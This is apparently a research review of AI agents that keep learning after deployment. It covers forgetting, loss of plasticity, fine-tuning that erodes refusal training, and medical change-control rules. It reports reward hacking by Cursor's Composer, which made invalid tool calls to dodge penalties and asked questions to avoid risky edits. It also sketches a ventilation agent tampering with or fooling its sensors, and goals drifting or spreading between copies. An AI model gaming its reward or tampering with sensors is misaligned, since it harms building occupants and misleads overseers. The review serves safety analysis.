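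*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, as they do here. Its results concern whether learning stabilizes, and an agent can stabilize on leaving the room shut permanently. To find the better outcome, it would have to keep the damper open for weeks while its records showed no benefit.

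## Forgetting, loss of plasticity and moving representations

Further learning can correct some of an agent's mistakes, but each update also changes parameters that its older skills depend on. After long training on a changing stream, a network may lose earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting) or become unable to learn anything new (loss of plasticity). Its internal features can also change meaning while a reward function that uses them stays the same. The evidence comes from image classifiers, simulated robots and language models. There don't seem to be comparable experiments on capable agents that learn from physical instruments.

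### Why a stream overwrites older skills

Suppose one part of the ventilation agent predicts how many extra kilowatt-hours of heating are needed when a damper is open for an hour. The prediction is $w_1 + w_2 s$, where $s$ is 0 in winter and 1 in summer. The true value is 1 in winter and 0 in summer, so the weights $(1, -1)$ would give correct predictions all year.

After a winter of readings, the weights are $(1, 0)$. In summer every reading has $s = 1$, and the prediction of 1 is too high. Both weights affect the summer prediction equally, so gradient descent lowers them equally and stops at $(0.5, -0.5)$. The summer prediction is now correct, but the winter prediction has fallen to half the true cost, and more summer readings won't correct it. If winter and summer readings had alternated, the same learning rule would have reached $(1, -1)$.

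More generally, an update of size $\eta$ on a new example changes the error on an old one by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

Training on a new example worsens the model's performance on an old one when their gradients point in opposing directions. With shuffled data, training soon returns to the old example and repairs the damage. In a stream, thousands of similar readings may come first, each pushing the parameters in nearly the same direction. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) calls this problem "catastrophic correlation".

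*Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* (Han, Gokay and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage training on video clips in their original order can do to an image encoder. The encoder had already learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and was then trained on a video of a walk through Venice lasting 1 hour 50 minutes. A simple nearest-neighbour test on the encoder's features identified 74.4% of ImageNet objects correctly before the video training and 1.8% afterwards.

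They then changed only the optimiser. With $g_t$ for the current gradient and $c_{t-1}$ for a running average of recent ones, the new optimiser removes the part of the gradient that repeats the recent direction:

$$u_t = g_t - \frac{g_t \cdot c_{t-1}}{\lVert c_{t-1} \rVert^2}\, c_{t-1}.$$

This kept the score at 51.8%, so the similarity of successive gradients accounts for much of the damage.

The effect isn't always so large. Han and colleagues also trained models from scratch on short clips of people handling objects. The models recognised actions with 54.9% accuracy when the clips were shuffled, 46.1% when the clips were loaded in order but successive batches came mostly from different videos, and 30.3% when successive batches continued the same videos. With a different video collection, the three figures were 46.3%, 44.7% and 43.5%.

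*Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (2023) had already matched the performance of training on shuffled data one example at a time, using suitable pre-training and a different pace of updates. It also found that momentum hurts performance. Momentum adds up past gradients, giving older ones less weight. If each gradient counts for 0.9 times as much as the next, identical gradients build up to a step ten times the normal size, whereas unrelated ones partly cancel.

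### Three ways to protect old skills

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) groups the remedies for forgetting into replay, regularisation and separate parameters.

Replay mixes stored examples into the new training data. If the summer data included some winter readings, the damper model would reach $(1, -1)$. Replay is the most direct remedy for forgetting, but it requires storage, and keeping old recordings may violate people's privacy. Recordings can also go out of date. Readings from before a renovation would train the ventilation agent for ducts that no longer exist.

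Regularisation penalises changes to the parameters that old skills rely on. A well-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ are the parameters after the old task and $F_i$ estimates how much that task depends on parameter $i$. Winter predictions depend only on $w_1$, so the penalty holds $w_1$ at 1, and the summer readings end up changing only $w_2$. This again gives $(1, -1)$. In a large network, most parameters serve several skills at once, and the solution is rarely so clean.

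The third approach freezes the old parameters and adds new ones for each task. This protects old skills well, but Chen and colleagues note that less of what the network learns on one task carries over to others. The agent also has to know which set of parameters to use. The date would be enough to choose between winter and summer sets, but most changes in a sensor stream have no label and no clear start.

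### Networks that stop learning

Protecting old skills leaves less room for new ones, a conflict that *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) calls the stability-plasticity dilemma. But networks can also lose the ability to learn even when nothing protects their old skills. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in several settings.

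| Experiment | What changed | Result with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Telling two kinds of ImageNet picture apart | A new pair of classes for each task | Up to 88% correct on early tasks; close to or below a linear model by task 2,000 |
| Classifying pictures from the CIFAR-100 collection | Five more classes at a time, up to 100 | After 40 classes, fell behind a network trained from scratch; 5% less accurate at 100 |
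| Simulated ant learning to walk | Friction, every 2 million steps | Did well until the first change, then worse and worse |
| The same ant | Nothing, for 50 million steps | Improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed; failed every episode after 20 million |

In the first experiment, each task had 1,200 training pictures and 200 test pictures, and the network went through the training pictures 250 times. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. In the second experiment, the network kept training on the old classes, which rules out forgetting as the explanation.

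The last row is the most worrying for agents that learn from sensors. The ant's surroundings stayed the same, but its behaviour kept changing, which changed the data it learned from. A ventilation agent might therefore lose its ability to learn even in a building that never changed.

Dohare and colleagues found that during the decline, the networks' weights grew, their units became more alike, and more units stopped responding. Many networks use units that output $\max(0, x)$. If $x$ is negative for every input, the output is always zero, and so is the gradient that would adjust the unit's incoming weights. The unit can then stay dead indefinitely. In a test with 800 tasks of scrambled handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units died. Adam, a popular optimiser, increased this to about 60%.

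Their remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets the least useful units to random starting weights. It scores the usefulness of unit $i$ by a running average,

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\, u_i + 0.01\, |h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, this meant resetting about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates. It eliminated the loss of plasticity there. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also let the ant with constant friction keep improving throughout.

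The method preserves the ability to learn by resetting units the agent hasn't used lately, so an agent with safety duties could also lose skills it needs in emergencies. This is an inference from the formula for the score. A unit that responds only to smoke has an output near zero on ordinary days. After 1,000 updates with near-zero output, the unit retains $0.99^{1000}$ of its earlier score, or about 0.004%, and becomes a candidate for resetting.

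#### Gradual and abrupt change

Most tests of plasticity switch tasks abruptly, while seasons and sensor drift are gradual. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) tested whether the speed of change matters. A small network had to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, with new labels for every task. When the labels changed all at once, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance level within 50 tasks. When they changed in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, but steps of 50% helped only partly.

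Their explanation is that training leaves the parameters in a valley of the error surface. A small change moves the valley slightly, so gradient descent can follow it, but a sudden change may leave the parameters somewhere unfavourable. They prove this for error surfaces that are smooth and curve upwards around the minimum, which is an idealisation of real networks.

In an earlier test by Dohare and colleagues, however, networks lost plasticity with all six types of unit tried, even though the inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time. The learner had only five hidden units and was tracking a function too complex for it to represent, which may explain why the results differ. But an agent in a world much larger than itself is in a similar position. Gradual change probably helps, but it would be unwise to rely on it, especially since a sensor stream can also change abruptly, for example when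 a fan breaks.

### Learning from one reading at a time

Reinforcement learning usually relies on batches or on a store of past experience to even out noisy updates. Agents that discard each reading after using it have often failed. One reason is that a fixed step size in the parameters can produce a tiny or a huge change in the agent's predictions. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose how much the prediction should change and calculate the step from that. To correct a fraction $\eta$ of the current error in the value function, the step size is

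$$\alpha = \frac{\eta}{\lVert \nabla V(s) \rVert^2}.$$

Agents using this idea often did about as well in simulated robot tasks and video games as agents that store and replay experience. Each of their updates took less than a hundredth of the computation of an update in SAC, a common replay method.

The formula controls the prediction only for the current situation. Sharifnassab and colleagues acknowledge that when the gradient there is small, the step becomes large and may cause big unintended changes in other situations. They tried a safeguard, but it made no difference in their benchmarks. For an agent with safety duties, those other situations could include a rare emergency that no benchmark tests.

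Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, tested whether simulated robots could adapt in this way after conventional training. Each robot first continued its original task for 500,000 steps. Then something changed, and it had 1.5 million steps to adapt. These are the results for the method with the highest peak in each task:

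| Change | Success without adapting | Highest success while adapting | Average success while adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, one leg stuck | 6% | 97% | 75% |
| Four-legged robot, goals moved | 0% | 85% | 44% |
| Four-legged robot, slippery floor | 0% | 68% | 28% |
| Arm pushing a cube, goal moved | 0% | 78% | 23% |
| Humanoid carrying a box, joints impaired | 8% | 25% | 12% |

The peaks somewhat overstate performance, because each is the best of about 150 tests in a run. The slippery floor also had a negative friction coefficient, which no real floor has. Still, the walking robots clearly adapted and did much better than robots that learned from batches. The arm recovered and then declined to about 20%. Vitchutripop and colleagues deliberately left forgetting out of their study, so the results don't show whether a robot that learned to walk with a stuck leg could still walk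 normally after a repair.

### What further training does to safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, then often train them further for particular uses. If later training can overwrite older skills, it can overwrite refusals too. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested this on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on four harmless tasks in turn: following general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each task, they measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a standard test that got past the model's safety training.

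| Method of later training | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random sample of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions in parameter space for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Only examples with medium-sized gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

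Before any of this training, the rate was 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for LLaMA-3.1. The figures in the table are averages over the four stages and three runs, and results differed widely between stages. For LLaMA-3.1, the best method's standard deviation was 17.3 points, almost as large as its average. EWC did slightly better than ordinary training on LLaMA-3.1 in this test, although Bach and colleagues write that it made the model less safe. It did worse on HarmBench, which has more varied attacks, at 31.0% compared with 27.8% for ordinary training.

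On four tests of reasoning and common sense, no two methods differed by more than about three points for any model, although their attack success rates differed by up to 26 points. A developer who checked only those tests could easily have missed the loss of safety.

The best method in the table discards examples that would change the model a lot. In a separate experiment with a single round of training, 3,000 harmless examples with large gradients raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 to 18.4%, while 3,000 with medium gradients raised it to 5.8%. Bach and colleagues suggest that large gradients occur where a task conflicts with the model's safety training, and that training on such examples moves the model back towards its state before safety training. Their measurements of the models' outputs fit this explanation, though the evidence from gradient directions is weaker. Selecting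 the examples increases computation by 51%.

#### Whether this extends to agents trained on sensors

These results concern language models, and refusing a request in text has no exact counterpart in a ventilation system. But an agent might learn in a simulator to stop its fans when a smoke detector goes off, so that it doesn't spread smoke through the building. For the erosion to carry over to this behaviour, three things would have to hold:

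1. The behaviour comes from training, not from a fixed rule in the controller.
2. It depends on parameters that later learning changes.
3. Later experience rarely calls for it, so nothing restores it.

All three are plausible. If the building has no fire for three years, no reading will exercise the behaviour. The weights on the detector's input would survive, because an input of zero gives them no gradient, but the layers they feed into would keep changing. Designers could avoid the problem with a hard-wired switch that stops the fans, or reduce it with regular simulated fire drills, which are a form of replay. A switch is feasible for smoke but harder to build for a broad disposition such as not tampering with sensors.

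Bach and colleagues' remedy of discarding examples with large gradients might do harm when applied to sensor data. In their data, these examples were mostly questions that required short answers, which conflicted with the models' tendency to write long ones. In a sensor stream, large gradients would tend to come from surprising readings, so an agent that discarded them could fail to learn from the first gas leak it encountered.

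Another option is to restrict the updates themselves. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, deal with the opposite problem, in which safety training erodes a model's general abilities. They compute gradients on a small set of general tasks and remove from each safety update the part that lies in those directions. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the update becomes

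$$\tilde g = g - U U^\top g.$$

With this change, the average improvement across tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness rose from 34% to 43% for one model and from 20% to 33% for another. Developers could reverse the roles and protect safety behaviour while an agent learns new tasks. The protection would cover only the behaviours in the reference set, and it is approximate because it ignores the curvature of the error surface, so small errors could add up over years of updates.

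### A fixed reward that reads changing features

Later training can erode safety training by changing the agent's behaviour. A less familiar risk is that the agent's reward could change without anyone editing it. This could happen when the reward is computed from learned features instead of raw measurements.

Suppose an encoder summarises each state as two features, and the reward is the first one. A safe state has features $(0.8, 0.3)$ and a harmful state has $(0.5, -0.6)$, so the agent prefers the safe state by 0.8 to 0.5. Further training then rotates the features by 45 degrees. The new first feature is

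$$z_1' = z_1 \cos 45^\circ - z_2 \sin 45^\circ,$$

and the rewards become

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.3}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.35 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.5 + 0.6}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.78.$$

The agent now prefers the harmful state because its reward function, though unchanged, measures something different when applied to the rotated features. The encoder has lost no information, since rotating the features back would recover the old ones exactly. The agent's goal also hasn't shifted through experience or reflection.

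Prediction training doesn't prevent representations from moving. If a decoder turns the features into a forecast, rotating the features and applying the opposite rotation inside the decoder leaves the forecasts unchanged. The prediction error doesn't change either, so engineers who monitored only that error would miss the rotation.

A reward computed directly from the duct sensor isn't exposed to this risk, but it can't use anything the agent has inferred about the rooms. LeCun's intrinsic cost is meant to be immutable, yet it scores a state estimate from a learned model, so the score for the same situation can change when the model does. Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward the agent's beliefs instead of its sensor readings has the same weakness, as do probes that engineers trained on an earlier version of the features.

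#### Evidence for and against

None of the experiments above placed a fixed reward on a changing encoder, so the argument is an inference without direct evidence. The indirect evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues describe new training as disturbing the features that encode a model's earlier behaviour, which is the first step of the argument. The Venice experiment shows that a stream can change an encoder drastically. But Han and colleagues compared all the pictures using the encoder's new features, and a linear classifier retrained on those features still scored only 6.1%, so the information was largely gone. A fixed reward would presumably have failed there too, but because the features were destroyed rather than rotated.

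Theory also gives a reason to doubt that clean rotations are common. If a change doesn't affect the error, the gradient has no component in that direction, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't push the network towards it. Features could still rotate through the accumulated effect of many finite steps, through optimisers such as Adam that rescale each parameter separately, or through random resets. Features seem more likely to change because new data require it, with some mixture of rotation, stretching and loss. Even without a clean rotation, enough change in the direction that the reward depends on can cause a reversal, and in the example 19 degrees is enough.

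One could test this with fairly modest resources by training an encoder on a long video stream and regularly applying a reward function fitted at the start. The adaptive world model that NYU CDS described would be a good candidate if its adjustments change the encoder.

#### Remedies

Engineers could keep a set of recorded states whose correct order they know, and recompute the rewards after every update. In the example, the safe state's lead falls from 0.30 to 0.14 after a rotation of 10 degrees, so this check would give some warning before the order reverses. The engineers could then refit the reward to the recorded states. The corrected reward would be $(z_1' + z_2')/\sqrt 2$, which restores the original 0.8 and 0.5. This method protects only against changes that affect the recorded states or similar states.

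A frozen encoder deals with the cause. The reward reads features from a copy $E_0$ whose parameters never change,

$$r = w \cdot E_0(o),$$

while the rest of the agent continues to learn with its own encoder. Unlike freezing the whole agent, this leaves the agent free to improve its predictions and skills.

But the copy can't learn either. If builders add a new wing, or a new type of sensor replaces the old one, $E_0$ may map the unfamiliar readings to meaningless features. Sensor drift would also change the frozen encoder's output by changing its input. And an agent that plans has to score states it hasn't reached yet. If its world model predicts the new features, another learned component must translate them into the old ones before the reward function can use them, and engineers would have to keep that component accurate as the agent's features change.

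## Whether a deployed agent should keep learning

An agent that keeps learning after deployment can adapt to new conditions, but after enough updates it is no longer the agent that engineers tested. Freezing the agent preserves the tested policy, though the world may have changed since the test. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches using a capable agent on physical instruments, so the evidence comes from software products, small simulations and medical models that people retrain on a schedule.

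### The case for learning

Behdin and colleagues argue for learning after release in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The world is more complex than any agent can represent, so no policy within the agent's reach is best in every situation.
2. The world also keeps changing, partly because of the agent's own actions, so a fixed policy gets worse.
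3. The agent still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing.
4. An agent that adjusts its policy to this reward will do better than one that ignores it.

Behdin and colleagues extend to safety the argument that the best agent never stops learning. Engineers can test a frozen policy exhaustively, but only under the conditions they know about. When conditions change, the policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and both are risky.

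Their commercial examples are Cursor Tab and Lyft. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

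$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so suggesting pays only when $p$ is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes Lyft's ride-matching system. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system brought in over $30 million of extra revenue a year and shortened pickup times. Lyft first ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in live use to compare their effects.

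These results show that learning after release can work commercially, but they are weaker evidence against freezing the model. Cursor, for example, compared its new model with the old one, not with a copy of the new model that had stopped learning.

A simulated pendulum does provide that comparison. The agent applies a torque $A$ to raise a hinged rod and hold it upright. With $\theta$ for the rod's angle from upright and $\dot\theta$ for its speed, the reward at each step is

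$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,A^2).$$

Behdin and colleagues saved a copy of the learner's policy every 30,000 steps during a run of 250,000 steps, then tested the copies without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learner when the joint was clean. When rust gradually increased the joint's friction, the copies failed because they had never learned to push hard enough, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

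### When the reward comes from an ageing sensor

Only the joint rusts in this experiment, and the reward always uses the true angle. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and acknowledge that a degrading sensor could corrupt it. If the reward had instead relied on a decayed angle sensor that reported "upright" when the rod leaned by ten degrees, it would have been highest at that lean. The learner would have become better at holding the rod at the wrong angle while receiving high rewards.

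The same thing could happen in the office building. Suppose the ventilation agent sets the fans from the room-booking calendar and uses the carbon dioxide sensor only for its reward, which penalises readings above 800 ppm and energy use. The sensor's readings fall by 100 ppm a year for the same air, so after two years a reading of 800 means 1,000. A frozen agent runs the fans as before, and the air stays at 800. A continual learner finds that it can slow the fans until the reading is back at 800. With outdoor air at 420 ppm, this takes only

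$$\frac{800 - 420}{1000 - 420} \approx 66\%$$

of the original airflow. The learner saves energy and earns more reward, while people breathe staler air. Freezing would not help an agent that steers by the same sensor, because it would respond to the low readings too.

Whether learning helps therefore depends on what has degraded:

| What degrades | Is the reward still accurate? | Frozen agent | Continual learner |
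|---|---|---|---|
| A fan or joint | Yes | Gets worse | Can recover |
| A sensor that the agent only steers by | Yes | Gets worse | Can relearn what the readings mean |
| A sensor that supplies the reward | No | Gets worse if it also steers by this sensor | Learns the wrong behaviour |

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, tested the case in the middle row with a simulated body looking for food. A controller with 20 parameters steers the body for a limited time, after which a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over. Controllers last up to twenty times longer near food, so those that find it leave more copies. Once the population had learned to steer towards food, Shkolnikov reversed the left and right signals. Frozen populations then spent less than 1% of their time near food. Populations that kept mutating recovered in all three runs, and did better than any constant push could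 have. They could recover because food still prolonged a controller's life, even with the signals reversed.

The condition on the reward is easy to meet when the reward is a keypress or a completed ride, since neither needs calibration. For gas sensors, meeting it depends on maintenance. If technicians recalibrated the building's sensor every three months, the error would stay below about 25 ppm at the assumed rate of drift, and the case for learning would apply again. Many of the measurements that Silver and Sutton want to use as rewards would need similar maintenance.

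### The case against learning

People have developed the case against mainly for language-model agents that learn on the job:

1. Before release, developers choose what the agent learns from, but after release the job determines it.
2. Some jobs reward conduct that the developers don't want.
3. Learning makes rewarded conduct more common and may also change the agent's goals.
4. The tests before release covered only the agent's original conduct and goals.

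The test results therefore become less and less informative about the deployed agent. None of these premises involves language, so the argument also applies to agents trained on sensor data. Similarly, people whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about how they spend their time.

#### Reward hacking in a deployed product

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which the company updates from user reactions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports two reward hacks in production. The training software originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions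 instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The engineers saw from monitoring data that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward.

A sensor system could have the same loophole. If a building's software discards readings that carry a fault code, an agent that can trigger the code could learn to do so whenever air quality is about to worsen.

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live learning than in simulation, but also easier to catch. In simulation, cheating just raises the model's score, but real users complain about it, which alerts developers to the hack. This defence depends on people noticing the problem, and office workers often can't tell when carbon dioxide levels are high.

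Shkolnikov's simulation also produced an unintended strategy. In an easier version of the task, a weak built-in guidance force brought the body close to the food. The population learned to push constantly backwards, which kept the body from turning and let it settle just inside the feeding area. This strategy used none of the sensors, and a hand-built controller that did use them performed better. The strategy was harmless. Shkolnikov lists the erosion of alignment as a risk that the mechanism implies but the experiment did not test.

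#### Reflection and copying

Goals may also change through reflection. A language-model agent that works for months may think about what its instructions are for and conclude that they are special cases of some simpler principle. People sometimes move from everyday morality to utilitarianism in this way. If the agent stores that conclusion, it can affect everything the agent does later.

This seems to require language, or at least some way for the agent to represent its own goals and reason about them. A robot built on a language model has that ability, but a controller that maps readings to damper settings doesn't. Ordinary reward can still change a sensor-trained agent's learned values, even if the agent never reflects on them.

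Goals could also spread between copies of an agent, either through language, such as persuasive notes written to a shared memory, or through shared parameter updates, which don't depend on language. In the earlier example, the ventilation agent opens a bypass by accident about five times a year, and needs five accidents to learn that blowing fresh air at the sensor is rewarded. If the agents in 100 buildings pooled their experience in one set of parameters, they would have about 526 accidents a year between them, and all of them would have the trick after about three and a half days. But pooling would also let engineers compare similar buildings and notice one whose sensor had drifted.

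#### Tests that go out of date

People who test language-model agents have trouble faking months of memories. They can write a large artificial memory, but it won't contain the chains of cause and effect that months of work would produce. A sensor-trained agent's experience is just as hard to reproduce, and it may be stored only in parameters that nobody can read.

Repeating the tests during use would help, but it would take extra work. Continued learning lets developers correct a fault as soon as they find it instead of waiting for the next release. Behdin and colleagues add that an agent that keeps learning could adapt to new safety rules. The first benefit requires people to detect the fault, and the second requires them to supply a reward that reflects the new rule.

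### Designs between freezing and free learning

Designers can limit what changes, or how far it changes. For example, they could bound the updates. Let $p$ be the chance, measured in testing, that the agent does something dangerous on a given day. If no update changes the probability of any event that day by more than $\delta$, then after $N$ updates the chance of a dangerous action is at most

$$p + N\delta.$$

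With $\delta$ at 0.01 percentage points and an update every ten minutes, the bound rises by 1.44 points a day and passes 100% within 70 days, so small steps alone guarantee very little. If the developers cap the total change from the tested version at one percentage point, the chance stays below $p$ plus one point however long the agent runs. If $p$ was 0.1%, that could still be eleven times the tested risk. Engineers can only estimate the total change by checking a sample of situations, and the cap may prevent adaptation that the agent needs. Both bounds also assume that the building stays the same, but the case for continued learning is based on the building changing.

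Another option is to update the world model but not the reward function. This would work well for the rusting pendulum, because an agent that plans with the pendulum's equations would only have to re-estimate one number, the friction in the joint, and could keep the same reward function. It would not help with a drifting reward sensor, because the world model would learn to predict the false readings and the planner would choose actions to maximise them.

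It could even make tampering easier to learn. The world model might learn from a single accidental opening of the bypass that fresh air at the sensor lowers the reading, and the planner would then choose the bypass because it scores −1 instead of −6. An agent that learned only from rewards needed five accidents. Keeping the reward function fixed is therefore safest when the reward is hard to exploit. If the reward is computed from the world model's features, the meaning of those features can also shift, as in the rotation example.

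Behdin and colleagues recommend a fallback policy that engineers can activate if the learner behaves unexpectedly. In the office building, this could be a fixed fan speed with every damper open, which would waste energy but need no sensors. A saved copy of the learner's own policy would be riskier, since the saved pendulum policies failed once the joint had rusted. Switching the system off can also be unsafe, for example if it controls a drone in flight or the only fan in a crowded room.

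The fallback also needs a reliable trigger. If engineers switch to it when the reward drops, they won't switch in the drifting-sensor example, where the reward rises. An inspector's handheld meter would provide an independent check.

### Change control plans for medical devices

Medical regulators already have a procedure for models that change. In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without submitting each one for review. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and validated, and assess their impact.

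FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan for changes allows it to retrain the model for speed, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained model that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go into use without a new submission. A version for a different dose of the imaging drug would need a new submission, because the plan doesn't include that change.

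The rules also allow automatic updates. According to StarFish Medical, a medical-device company, the 2025 guidance covers models that learn continuously. In the webinar, FDA staff suggested defining guardrails for the range of automatic updates, but recommended including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. That recommendation suits scheduled retraining much better than an agent that changes every ten minutes in ways nobody can list beforehand.

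The impact assessment has to compare each modified version with the original device to guard against slow decline. If engineers compared each version only with the previous one and tolerated a loss of one percentage point, twenty updates that each lost half a point would all pass, and the device would end up ten points worse.

#### Eleven assessments of a sepsis model

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built software to support such plans and tried it on a sepsis model. At each assessment, the software adds a batch of data, retrains the model and tests it on the same 4,067 patients, whose records it never uses for training. It then decides whether to release the new model. Separately, it raises an alarm if the model already in use seems to be at risk. Its drift score is the share of input features whose distribution has changed significantly.

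| Assessment | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | New model | Alarm for old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the same hospital | 0.72–0.75 | 0 | Approved | No |
| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 0.81 | 0.41 | Approved with extra monitoring | No |
| 7 | Clean batch, but contaminated training data | 0.70 | 0 | Sent for clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.70 | 1.00 | Approved | Yes |
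| 9 | Clean batch | 0.82 | 0.03 | Approved | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.43 | 1.00 | Rejected | Yes |

Afdideh and colleagues designed the last five batches to produce particular decisions, so these results mostly confirm that the software follows its rules. The rejected model missed more than half of the sepsis cases, but its AUROC was 0.91, almost the same as the other models', so a check on AUROC alone would have accepted it.

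The model at assessment 8 had slightly lower sensitivity than the one sent for review at assessment 7. The software approved it anyway, because its alarm mechanism postpones the comparison with the original model. Afdideh and colleagues argue that replacing the old model is more urgent when it is at risk. But postponing the comparison also relaxes a check when the incoming data are most unusual.

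A more realistic test of the drift score used unaltered data from two hospitals. At the threshold for minor drift, the score raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the same hospital. It detected the change of hospital in none of the 100-patient batches, 11% of the 200-patient batches and all of the 500-patient batches. A small clinic could therefore wait a long time for a warning.

The score detects changes in the inputs but not in how they relate to the outcome. An agent's actions could also prevent the score from detecting sensor drift. In the ageing-sensor example, the learner slows the fans until the readings return to 800 ppm, so the distribution of readings may look normal. Engineers would be more likely to notice the drift if they also monitored fan speeds.

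#### What a fixed test set can miss

A fixed test set measures how well a model handles old cases, which may no longer be the most relevant. In a second trial, Afdideh and colleagues retrained a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. From the eighth round, the software rejected every new version because its score on the fixed test set had fallen below the released model's 0.742. On the incoming scans, the versions in rounds 8 to 11 scored at least 0.90, higher than in any earlier round. The later scans may have been easier, but a model's score on a fixed test set can also fall because the model has adapted to new data. After a renovation, for instance, engineers would have to add new cases to the ventilation agent's test set and decide which old ones still mattered.

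Rejecting a model also doesn't remove the data that degraded it. The AEGIS design has experts review new data before they join the training set, but the sepsis trial added every batch automatically. After the last assessment, the 25,000 corrupted records made up 51% of the training data for the next round.

### Why recorded data can't fully test an agent

The sepsis test works with old records because a new prediction about a past patient can't change what happened to that patient. An agent's actions, however, would have changed the recorded readings. If engineers replay a day when the meeting room's damper stayed shut, and the new agent opens it at ten o'clock, the replay continues with the readings from a shut damper. The agent then seems to have wasted energy.

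Statisticians can correct for this to some extent. Let $\pi_0$ be the controller that made the recording, $\pi$ the new agent and $G$ the total reward over $n$ steps. The new agent's expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[ G \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\pi_0(a_t \mid h_{t-1})} \right].$$

Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded stretches in which the old controller happened to act as the new agent would. It doesn't require a model of the building, because the building's responses cancel out of the ratio used to compute the weights. But it fails if the old controller never took some action that the new agent would take.

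Even records from a controller that acts at random can only be used to test a new agent over short periods. If the controller chose between two settings every ten minutes, and the new agent never chooses at random, one recorded hour in 64 would match the agent's choices. Only about one recorded day in $2 \times 10^{43}$ would match. The records therefore can't be used to measure the agent's slow effects, such as people returning to a room after two weeks of fresh air.

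Cursor's engineers face a version of this problem when they train Cursor Tab. After each update, they have data only on the previous model's suggestions, so they release the new model and collect users' reactions to it. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, whereas a ventilation agent that acts every ten minutes makes 144 decisions a day. At that rate, an agent in one building would take about 7,600 years to make as many decisions as Cursor Tab handles requests in a day.

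Recordings are still useful for checking whether a world model correctly predicts the results of the old controller's actions. Engineers can then test the agent inside the world model or a simulator, but the results are least reliable where the agent does something the recordings don't cover. A live trial shows the real response and can be fairly safe with a fallback policy and independent meters, but it takes time. If each trial needs two weeks to capture people's reactions, engineers can test at most 26 versions a year, while an agent that updates every ten minutes produces 52,560.
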